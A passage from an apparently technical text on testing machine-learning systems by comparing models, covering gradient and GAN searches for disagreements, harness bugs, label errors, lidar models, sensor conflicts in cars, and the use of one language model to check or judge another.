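where j is the chosen network, the sum runs over all the others, and F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c for input x. The constant λ₁ sets how much weight the chosen network gets. Suppose three networks each give a photograph a 90% probability of showing a car. With λ₁ at 1, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker version leaves two networks at 85% and drops the third to 30%, the total rises to 1.4.

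To find such a change, the program calculates the gradient, which shows how the total would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then changes the input one step at a time, keeping the networks' weights fixed, until the chosen network's answer differs from the others'. Training a network uses the same calculus to adjust its weights.

A search like this can find the same weakness repeatedly. To prevent that, Pei and colleagues added a second term, λ₂ × f_n(x), where f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. They call the share of neurons that the tests have activated "neuron coverage". In three runs on digits, the extra term moved the generated images 7% to 30% further from their seeds on average and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Tests can reach high coverage without being thorough. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing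 For Deep Learning*, reached 100% neuron coverage of one of the same digit networks with two images and could still find many more disagreements.

Other rules keep the inputs plausible. The program may make a whole picture lighter or darker, cover one rectangle of it, or add small black specks like dirt on a lens. To keep an Android app working, the program may only add entries to the manifest, a file that lists the app's components and permissions.

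Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds for each network.

| Task | Disagreements found per network |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 |
| Photographs of objects | 1,969 to 1,996 |
| Steering a car from camera images | 1,720 to 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 789 to 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 2,000 |

On average, the program took about a second on a laptop to find each one. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road scene, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

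With one predictor and one reference, the choice of j determines what the search finds. The search tends to find errors by the predictor when it pushes the predictor away from an answer that the reference keeps, and false alarms when it pushes the reference away instead. False alarms are also useful because they show where the reference should abstain.

### Searching with only the outputs

The gradient method needs access to every network's internals, so it can't be used with a lidar clustering program or a model that a company offers only over the internet. DiffGAN needs only the output probabilities of two image classifiers. It makes new images with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones.

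1. Draw 100 random lists of 100 numbers each, and let the generator turn each list into an image.
2. Run both classifiers on every image. The score for disagreement is the distance between their two sets of probabilities, plus 1 if their top answers differ. Two classifiers with the same top answer are always less than 1 apart, so any real disagreement outranks a mere difference in confidence.
3. Give each image a second score for how little it resembles the disagreements found so far.
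4. Keep the lists with the best scores, combine pairs of them, make small random changes and repeat until the time runs out.
5. Discard images that the discriminator rejects, or that have a structural similarity below 40% to the closest real image.

For the two digit classifiers with 82 natural disagreements, an hour's search found about 5,000. Over eight pairs of classifiers, the search found on average four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz, an earlier program that alters existing images. Without the second score, the search on one pair of photograph classifiers found 35% more disagreements, but a measure of their variety fell by more than two thirds.

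### Unrealistic inputs and similar models

A generated picture may not show anything recognisable, in which case neither classifier can be right. Aghababaeyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge samples of images that had made classifiers disagree. DiffGAN filters its images, but by majority verdict 9% to 20% of its digits were still invalid, depending on the pair of classifiers, as were 22% and 29% of its photographs in the two pairs they checked. DRfuzz did worse, with 18% to 42% of its images invalid.

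A search for disagreements can even favour invalid inputs, because programs differ most easily where nobody has defined the right answer. Liang and colleagues, whose programming-contest study is described above, measured this in 2026 with tests written by language models. They added mutated versions of the tests, kept those that caught the most faulty programs, and took the right answers from a single accepted program. By this measure, mutation raised the share of faulty programs caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. When they discarded every test on which the other accepted programs failed or gave a different answer, the gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Asking the language model for the same number of new tests worked 6 to 19 points better than mutating the old ones.

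Even a determined search may find hardly any disagreements between similar models. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit network to see when their method would fail. When the training sets of two networks differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With 100 different images it needed 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it needed 257. Changing the architecture had more effect, with one extra filter per layer reducing the average to 70 steps. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 images designed to fool a digit classifier made the two models under test disagree.

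Similar models are a more serious problem than invalid inputs. Invalid inputs waste reviewers' time, but reviewers can recognise and discard them. Searching for disagreements between two models cannot reveal an error that both make on every version of an input. Pei and colleagues thought such errors unlikely because different teams usually build their networks independently. This seems too optimistic, since the language models described earlier often chose the same wrong answers.

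The number of disagreements that a search finds is also a poor guide to how often each system fails in use. For the digit pair, Aghababaeyan and colleagues had 1,000 valid generated images labelled. The more accurate classifier alone was right on 742 of them, the other alone on 121, and neither on 137, a ratio of about six to one in favour of the better classifier. On the original test images, the two classifiers made 50 and 74 errors and disagreed 82 times, which implies a ratio of at most four to one, and probably closer to two to one. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* that tests chosen to expose failures may not represent the inputs a system meets in operation. Estimating an error rate therefore still requires a random sample, although a search is good for finding faults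 to fix.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) note in *Testing Deep Learning Models* that a difference between two outputs does not show which system is at fault. It may be neither. The causes below start with those that can explain many alarms at once, followed by those that must be judged case by case.

1. Rerun the case from the stored recordings with the same versions of all the code. If the disagreement disappears, look for a fault in the test harness, which is the code that feeds inputs to a model and turns its raw output into a result.
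2. Draw both outputs on the same picture or trace, and check the units, clocks, coordinates and definitions.
3. Ask whether the input has a single right answer.
4. Only then compare the predictor and the reference, using a third source of evidence, and allow for the possibility that both are wrong.

Rerunning a case will not expose a harness fault that occurs every time, and the total score may not either. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of clips. One clip in each pair shows something physically possible and the other something impossible, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The harness treats whichever clip the model predicts better as the possible one. It ran each pair under four settings that gave the model different lengths of video to predict from.

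While checking their code, Huo and colleagues found that the harness had included empty entries, as zeros, when it averaged the model's prediction errors. Fixing this raised the accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the results for 11 pairs, of which six improved and five got worse. Eight of the 11 went from right under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse. The changes probably cancelled out because the model was performing at about chance, where a fault that scrambles a few results will correct about as many as it spoils.

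Huo and colleagues also deliberately changed how the harness scored the early part of each clip. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, but the number of pairs judged correctly fell from 228 to 226. This happened because the accuracy figure leaves out pairs on which the four settings split two against two, and the change produced more of these. The result changed for 214 pairs and got worse for 114 of them. Huo and colleagues studied only two revisions of one harness, both of which they already knew about, so their results do not show how common such faults are.

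A bug in a consistency check's comparison code may add false alarms and hide real disagreements while the total number of flagged cases stays the same. Whenever that code changes, a team should run a fixed set of stored cases through the old and new versions and compare the results case by case.

### Doubtful labels and ambiguous inputs

Disagreement can also reveal mistakes in the answers recorded as correct. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, ran four well-known classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection in which each photograph has one of 1,000 labels. Each classifier had the recorded label among its five best guesses for more than 90% of the photographs. For 2,269 photographs, or 4.5%, none of the four did. Liem and Panichella assumed that the label, as well as the classifiers, could be wrong, and looked for reasons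 why it was missing from all four sets of guesses.

To sort the cases, they used the Shannon entropy of each classifier's output,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of label i. The entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain of one label, 1 if it divides its probability equally between two, and about 10 if it spreads it evenly over all 1,000.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Example |
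|---|---|---|
| All four miss the label, with high entropy | The picture shows no clear object | Automatic cropping had reduced a picture of a kneepad to a white patch |
| All four miss the label but agree on another, with low entropy | Another object is more prominent | All four were certain that a picture labelled "bucket" showed a baseball |
| All four miss the label on many pictures of one class | The class is hard to recognise by sight | "Velvet", missed in 18 of 50 pictures |
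| The classifiers often confuse two classes | The labels overlap in meaning | "Laptop" pictures classified as "notebook" 114 times out of 200 |

The kneepad picture is really a harness problem. People had labelled the full photograph, and the classifiers received a crop without the kneepad.

Liem and Panichella picked out examples but did not count how many of the 2,269 labels were wrong. The four classifiers also learned from the same training images, so they may share mistakes. When all four disagree with a label, that is a good reason for a person to check it, but not enough to change it automatically.

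Pei and colleagues ran a more controlled test by changing the labels of 30% of the nines in a collection of digit images to "1" and training a network on the result. They then generated images that this network classified as 1 and a network trained on the clean collection classified as 9, and looked for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the false labels. However, training the second network required a clean collection, which a team with doubtful labels usually lacks. They also don't report how many correctly labelled images the method wrongly flagged.

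Reviewers need a way to record that an input has no right answer. Liang and colleagues gave their two reviewers five options: valid, outside the permitted range, malformed, ambiguous, or not enough information. Each reviewer judged every input separately, without knowing what the programs had done with it. Hiding the outputs would make sense for heart strips too, because a cardiologist who knows which answer came from the new network may favour or distrust it.

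### Third opinions and majority votes

If the harness, the alignment and the input are all sound, a third system can help decide between the other two. In the invented heart example, the check raised 640 alarms, and the predictor was wrong in 120 of them. Suppose a third program is wrong on 4% of strips, independently of the other two. It will agree with the reference on about 115 of the 120 strips where the predictor is wrong, and on about 21 of the 520 where the predictor is right. Reviewers who look only at these 136 alarms will find that 85% are predictor errors, compared with 19% of all 640, and will miss only about five of the 120.

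This depends heavily on the third program's errors being independent of the reference's. If it repeats half of the reference's mistakes, it will agree with the reference on 260 of the 520 strips. The reviewers then have to check 375 alarms, of which only 31% are real errors.

Multiple-implementation testing uses the most common answer of several systems in place of a label. It also marks a correct system wrong when most of the systems make the same error. In the same example, the predictor and the reference are both wrong on 80 strips without raising an alarm. The third program is right on about 77 of these but is outvoted every time. A team could instead raise an alarm whenever the three disagree. That would catch those 77 or so errors but add about 371 false alarms from the third program's own mistakes.

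When Sekhon and Fleming used several digit networks as an oracle, the method accepted some wrong answers because all the networks gave similar labels, and it flagged several correct ones. They don't give counts. Guerriero and colleagues identify a likely cause of the wrong acceptances. Networks that learn from the same data inherit its gaps, so they can all go wrong together when conditions in use differ from that data. A vote can also do worse than its best member, as it did when the 15 language models answered questions on Colombian law.

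Pei and colleagues used majority votes to label their generated images automatically. Adding 100 of these images to the training data improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. But the search was designed to change one network's answer while the others kept their original answer for the seed image, so the vote mostly repeated that answer. If all the networks had misclassified the seed, the vote would have labelled the new image wrongly too, even if the change had led one network to the right answer.

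A team that labels some of the disagreements can learn which system to trust on which inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues trained a random forest on 700 labelled disagreements between two classifiers. For the digit pair above, it picked the right classifier on 87% of the images that exactly one of them had read correctly. Judging by their labelled samples, always trusting the more accurate classifier would have been right about 74% of the time. Such a program can only choose between the two answers, and both were wrong on 9.5% to 13.7% of the disagreements across the four digit pairs.

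### Sorting conflicts between two lidar models

Bogdoll, Sartoris and colleagues (2024), in *Complementary Learning for Real-World Model Failure Detection*, sorted disagreements between a learned predictor and a reference on real roads. The predictor was trained on human labels to classify each lidar point as part of a moving object or not. The reference used a network trained without human labels to predict how points shift from one scan to the next. The reference then subtracted the car's own movement, grouped the points into objects, and counted an object as moving if it was faster than 4 kilometres per hour.

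The two models disagreed about roughly 5% of the points that both had classified in 20,350 frames from Karlsruhe, Germany. The team coloured the points by which model had classified them as moving and laid them over the camera image, a third source of evidence, so that a person could see what was there.

| At fault | Typical cases |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Moving cyclists and pedestrians classified as stationary, a parked car as moving, and mistakes with cars that were creeping or reversing |
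| Reference | Stationary objects classified as moving when the car turned or crossed a speed bump, and fast oncoming traffic as stationary |
| Both | Two walking pedestrians classified as stationary, and a parked car as moving |

The cases in the last row produced no disagreement, and Bogdoll and colleagues found them by looking through all the frames. They give examples but no counts, so the study does not show how often each model was wrong.

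The reference could abstain when the car is turning or crossing a speed bump, since the car can detect both. The drawback is that cars often turn at junctions, where pedestrians cross. The predictor repeatedly made mistakes in certain situations, such as at red lights, so the team knows which scenes to label for further training. Some disagreements may also come from how "moving" is defined. A person strolling at 3 kilometres per hour is moving, but falls below the reference's threshold even if the reference measures their speed perfectly.

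### Responding while the system is running

A car or a heart monitor can't wait for a reviewer to decide which side is wrong, so its designers have to choose in advance how it will respond to a disagreement. Since they don't know which side will be wrong, they should look for a response that does little harm in either case.

One option is to fall back on a simpler system or a safer action, as perception simplex does when it brakes for an obstacle that only the simple model has detected. If 19% of alarms are real, braking is worthwhile when a collision would be more than 4.3 times as bad as braking for nothing. Gentle braking for a possible pedestrian easily meets that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway with a lorry close behind may not.

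Slowing down is a milder response that gives the sensors time to record more frames. At a braking rate of 7.5 metres per second squared, a car that slows from 20 to 15 metres per second cuts its braking distance from 27 metres to 15. If the obstacle turns out not to exist, the passengers have lost a few seconds.

Asking a person works when there is time, as there usually is with a stored heart recording, but it works poorly for a car that may hit something in two seconds. People can also disagree with one another. The three experts who judged the generated images only had to decide whether each one was valid, yet their agreement was 70% on Cohen's kappa, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is complete agreement.

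The system should always log the disagreement, including both outputs, the original recordings, and the versions of the models and the harness. Without the versions, a reviewer may spend time investigating a fault that someone has already fixed.

#### The dispute over conflicting sensors

Some companies would rather avoid such conflicts. In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention". He asked which sensor the car should trust if they disagree with the cameras. He also wrote that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to increase safety, and that this ambiguity was why Waymo's robotaxis could not drive on highways. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public that November, in cars that still had lidar and radar.

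Companies that keep these sensors say that each type makes up for the limits of the others. In August 2024, Waymo described a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars that have overlapping views and are meant to work day and night in a range of weather. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has described a design with two separate perception systems. One uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, so that each can back up the other.

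Musk's question needs an answer, because a car without a good rule for conflicts between sensors could be more dangerous than one with cameras alone. But removing the other sensors also removes the warning that the camera may be wrong, without correcting the camera's errors. In the nuScenes comparison in the previous section, lidar found 72% of the objects within 10 metres that the camera detector had missed. A commercial camera system should miss far fewer. In one way that supports Musk's case, because a larger share of the remaining disagreements would be false alarms. None of these statements describes a trial of the same car with and without the extra sensors, so they do not settle which effect is larger.

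The argument also applies only to decisions made while driving, because a conflict that someone examines afterwards cannot make the car brake by mistake. Bogdoll and colleagues cite a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, as an example of using mismatches between radar and camera to select data. A company that prefers to drive with cameras alone could still fit lidar to some of its test cars and use it to find what the cameras miss, without using it to control the car.

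## Checking a language model with a second language model

An image classifier picks its answer from a fixed list, so a program can easily tell when two classifiers disagree. A language model writes free text, and two correct answers can look different. Two correct summaries of a court ruling, for example, may not share a single sentence. Short answers can differ too. If one model's answer to who wrote *Huckleberry Finn* is Mark Twain and another's is Samuel Clemens, both are right, but a program that compares the strings will wrongly report a disagreement.

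One solution is to have both models answer the question and then compare the meanings of their answers. This is easy if each answer ends in a number or an option letter, which a program can extract. Otherwise another model usually has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, and it can get this wrong. The alternative is to have only the predictor answer and use the reference to assess the result. The reference can write a verdict, in which case people usually call it a judge. It can instead calculate the probability of the answer, which takes less computation because it needs only one pass through the text.

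### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. It can also calculate these probabilities for a text that another model has written, and Gorbett and Jana turned them into two scores. Cross-model perplexity shows how improbable the reference finds the predictor's answer:

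CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ ln p(yₜ)).

T is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and p(yₜ) is the probability that the reference assigns to that token given the question and the earlier tokens. The lowest possible score is 1, for an answer in which every token has a probability of 100%.

The first section gave a wrong date, 1942, for the year the United States entered the Second World War. Suppose the reference model splits this date into four one-digit tokens and assigns them probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.02. The logarithms add up to −3.98, or about −1 per token, so the score is 2.7. For the right date, 1941, the last probability might be 0.95, and the score would be 1.03.

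Cross-model entropy uses the reference's whole set of probabilities at each position:

CME = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σ_w p(w) ln p(w),

where the second sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A high score means that the reference is itself unsure what should come next. In the example, 1941 and 1942 get exactly the same entropy score. They differ only in the last digit, and the reference sets its probabilities for that position before reading it. Entropy therefore can't expose a wrong date if the reference is confident of the right one. It can reveal questions that are hard for both models, and it is less sensitive to wording. A reference that expects "Mark" will find "Samuel" very improbable, which raises the perplexity, but the entropy at that position stays low.

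#### Results on four tasks

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They formed 14 or 15 pairs of these models for each task and asked up to 2,000 questions. The tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; TriviaQA, a set of factual questions given with or without a passage to read; and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that need several steps.

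They summarised each signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure used in the first section. AUROC is how often a wrong answer looks more suspect than a right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the pairs in which the reference's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the predictor's.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
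|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Reference's probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the two models' own answers differ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Spread of meanings in ten answers from the predictor | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

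Across all 15 pairs on MMLU, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73 and the predictor's own entropy averaged 0.59, as reported in the first section. Some of this gap comes from two models, OLMo-7B and the tiny Gemma-270M, whose own entropy did no better than chance on MMLU. Without the six pairs in which one of them was the predictor, the averages are 0.72 and 0.65, so the second model still helps, but by about half as much.

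Cross-model perplexity did much worse on the arithmetic problems, probably in part because it averages over the whole answer. Suppose the reference gives 99 tokens of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong digit a probability of 0.001. The score is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. If the wrong digit were the whole answer, the score would be 1,000. Averaging can't be the only problem, though, because scoring just the final number worked slightly worse than scoring the full text. The reference may also assign a fairly high probability to a final answer of 48 when the preceding text contains "6 × 7 = 48".

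Having the reference solve the problem itself avoids this, since it is not shown the faulty working. Comparing the final numbers gave an AUROC of 0.90. For a signal with only two values, such as "same" or "different", the AUROC is the average of the check's recall and the share of right answers that it lets pass. The heart strip example, with a recall of 60% and 94.7% of right answers passed, would score 0.77. Comparing numbers probably works better than comparing option letters because a sum has many possible wrong answers, whereas a four-option question has only three, which makes two models that both fail more likely to give the same answer.

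The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because many of the references were far better at arithmetic than the predictors. When Qwen-7B, which solved 90% of the problems, was used to check Llama-1B, which solved 37%, the AUROC was 0.985. But anyone who already has Qwen's answers could use them instead of Llama's. Perplexity makes more sense when there are too many questions for both models to answer. A system can score every answer with one pass and use the stronger model to answer only the questions whose answers look most suspect.

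A perplexity threshold needs to be tuned separately for each task. When Qwen-7B checked Llama-8B's answers to trivia questions, the average perplexity was about 46,000 where only Llama was wrong and 97 where both models were right, although a correct answer in the expected wording should score close to 1. A few extreme values can dominate such averages, but a threshold of 3 that works for short dates could easily flag many correct names.

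### References weaker than the predictor

In every pair of unequal size that Gorbett and Jana tested, the larger model checked the smaller one. They did not test the arrangement that the earlier sections recommend, in which a simpler model checks a more capable one. Pairs of similar accuracy give some reason for concern. Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B both scored 56% on MMLU, but when OLMo checked Mistral, the AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 for Mistral's own entropy. On TriviaQA with a passage, Qwen-7B was only one point more accurate than Mistral-7B, and its perplexity score had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy.

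*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by testing models as judges. It used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both predictors and judges. Each judge read the other models' solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, wrote out its own reasoning, and then accepted or rejected each solution. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but the relationship depended on difficulty. Problem-solving ability made little difference to judging on easy problems. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with ability, and on hard problems, ability helped only above a certain level.

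Wrong solutions from strong predictors were also harder to catch than those from weak ones, perhaps because strong models give more convincing reasoning for their mistakes. For strong predictors, and for very easy or very hard problems, filtering solutions with GPT-4o could bring no more benefit than filtering them with Qwen2.5-7B, because neither judge improved the results much.

Several weak judges may do better together. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes *Weaver*, a system that combines the judges' scores, with less weight on the unreliable ones, to select one of many answers to the same question. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how often the candidates include a right answer and how often the system picks one. *Weaver* did clearly better than a majority vote and narrowed this gap by an average of 14.5 percentage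 points.

### How often language models make the same mistake

The main limit on these checks is that the reference model may accept a wrong answer for the same reasons the predictor gave it. As the first section reported, when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues, who measured this rate, also fitted a regression to it. The regression predicts 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only 2 points. In a larger collection of 349 open models, having the same developer added 7 points and having the same underlying architecture added 8.

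Choosing a reference model from another company helps a little, but choosing a more accurate one can cancel the benefit. Accurate models may make the same errors because they learned similar things from similar text, or because the questions they still miss have an especially plausible wrong option that any model would be likely to choose. A consistency check misses the shared error in either case, but the reason matters for predicting whether a different reference would do better.

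Tieman and Markou tried to separate the two explanations. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly the wrong answers to each question attract models in general. They combined this estimate with the pair's error rates to calculate how often the two should give the same wrong answer by coincidence. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than this and 1 is the maximum, the pairs averaged about 0.14 over ten collections of questions, so tempting wrong answers do not explain all of the agreement.

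They also found a way to guess which pairs share fewer errors without any labelled questions. They asked all 38 models the same open-ended questions and compressed the answers with a file-compression program. If two models follow similar patterns, a file with both sets of answers compresses better. After they corrected for the frequency of individual characters, the excess agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not help identify pairs that share fewer errors. The link with compression was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 once accuracy and meaning were held fixed, so the method can help to shortlist references but can't replace testing them.

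#### Numerical estimates

Models also share errors outside multiple-choice questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 100,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of 2. They split the error into a part that a model repeats every time it answers the same question and a part that varies between attempts.

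The repeated part made up 91% of the variance for a typical model. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7%, while unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%. Asking the same model again is therefore a very poor way to check its answers to this kind of question.

Different models were also wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. All 15 overestimated quantities below roughly two million and underestimated larger ones. With this common trend removed, the correlation between two models' average errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key could have produced such a correlation, so Fortuna and Bertalanič audited the key. They found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, and leaving those questions out changed the models' average error per question by about 5%.

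In one experiment, copies of a model discussed their estimates for three rounds. The spread between their estimates fell by 93%, but the error they repeated on each question hardly changed. Because discussion can bring answers closer together without making them more accurate, a consistency check should compare the models' answers before they see each other's.

#### Forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Between pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act almost like a single forecaster.

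This conclusion is too strong, because the way Spiro measures errors would produce a high correlation anyway. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who pick random numbers between 0 and 1, for events of which half come true. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.083, so the correlation between the errors is

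0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

Two random number generators would therefore look almost as closely linked as the three language models. All three models' forecasts of how likely events were to happen were too high on average, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This is better evidence of a shared fault. If one of these models checked another, much of this bias would cancel out in the comparison and go undetected.

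### How shared errors mislead model judges

When there is no answer key, people often use one language model as a judge to measure how accurate other models are. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which the judge answers each question and marks another model right if the two answers match. The judge therefore marks a wrong answer right if it made the same mistake, and marks a correct answer wrong if its own answer is wrong.

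The two effects combine in this invented example. The judge answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right. When the judge and another model are both wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 900 |
| Both it and the judge right | 550 | 780 |
| It is right, the judge wrong | 50 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 80 |
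| Both wrong with the same answer | 90 | 48 |
| Marked right by the judge | 640 | 828 |

The judge gives the weaker model credit for 90 mistakes they share and marks 50 of its right answers wrong, so it overrates the model by 4 percentage points. The stronger model loses far more credit than it gains, so the judge underrates it by 7 points. Together, these errors reduce the measured gap between the two models from 30 points to 19. If the weaker model and the judge had picked their wrong answers at random, they would have matched on 50 of the 150 questions they both got wrong, and the weaker model's score would have been correct.

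Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges, each of which overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge therefore can't reliably show that a new model is more accurate than it is, which is often what people most want to know.

A judge could also read an answer and decide whether it seems right, without matching it to its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine such judges on 39 models, using 8,707 hard exam questions. They wanted to know whether judges favour models that resemble them, which required a measure of resemblance. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

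CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models were independent and spread the probability they don't give to the right option evenly over the wrong ones. If two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.79 would then give a CAPA of 0.39, compared with 0 for independent models. Because the formula treats all wrong options as equally likely, a question with one tempting wrong option also raises the score.

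Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. With accuracy held constant, similarity, measured by CAPA, still had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 with the judge's marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Excluding a judge's own answers is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

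### Gains from using another model family

A second model can still be a useful check, because two models can share far more errors than chance would predict and yet differ on many others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off*, measured how much judges help, using 37 open models and nine kinds of task. They compared the accuracy of all answers with the accuracy a system would reach if it kept generating answers until the judge accepted one.

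Suppose a predictor is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepted half of the wrong answers, the gain would be only 13 points.

Models gained least when they judged their own answers, somewhat more when the judge came from the same family, and most when it came from a different family. The more closely a judge's own solutions resembled the predictor's, the more of the predictor's wrong answers it accepted. The strongest families gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

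Part of the advantage of using a judge from another family may come from how Lu and colleagues calculated their averages. A strong judge's average for other families includes its results on much weaker predictors, whose mistakes Zhou and colleagues found easier to catch. The link with similarity suggests that the averaging doesn't explain all of the advantage, but a fairer test would compare judges from different families on the same predictor.

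Gains also depended on the type of question. They were largest for logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A judge can confirm that a finished Sudoku grid follows the rules without being able to solve the puzzle. Factual questions lack this advantage, because a judge that doesn't know the date of a treaty can't recognise the right one. It may be better to check those answers against a document than against another model's memory.

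#### Tests on recent models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, used newer ones to review 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

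There are two reasons to treat these figures with caution. Some records of Claude's reviews may not be its unedited output, and Song excluded one run for this reason. More importantly, the errors were planted. Claude may be much less likely to detect an error it made itself, having already judged it plausible, than one somebody added later. The experiment therefore can't measure how many of its own mistakes Claude would miss, or how many of those GPT-5.4 would also miss.

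*Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes the newest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judged which of two answers was better, and they were right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.56, higher than the 0.42 in the first section for leading models from different providers. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models barely changed the correlation between leading models. Small open models were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of leading models.

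A small open model's errors are nearly independent of a leading model's, but that may not make it the better reference. The next table tests this for 1,000 questions on which a leading model makes 80 errors, assuming these averages hold for the pair.

| Reference | Alarms | Predictor errors found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 65 | 32 | 50% | 40% |
| Small open model | 348 | 44 | 13% | 55% |

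The small model finds 12 more errors than the leading model, but reviewers must check 283 more cases. If they instead checked the leading model's 65 alarms and 283 of the remaining cases at random, they would expect to find about 47 errors in total. The small model is therefore too inaccurate here for its independence to help. A small model that was right 85% of the time with the same low correlation would be a much better choice, finding about 61 of the 80 errors with 192 alarms.

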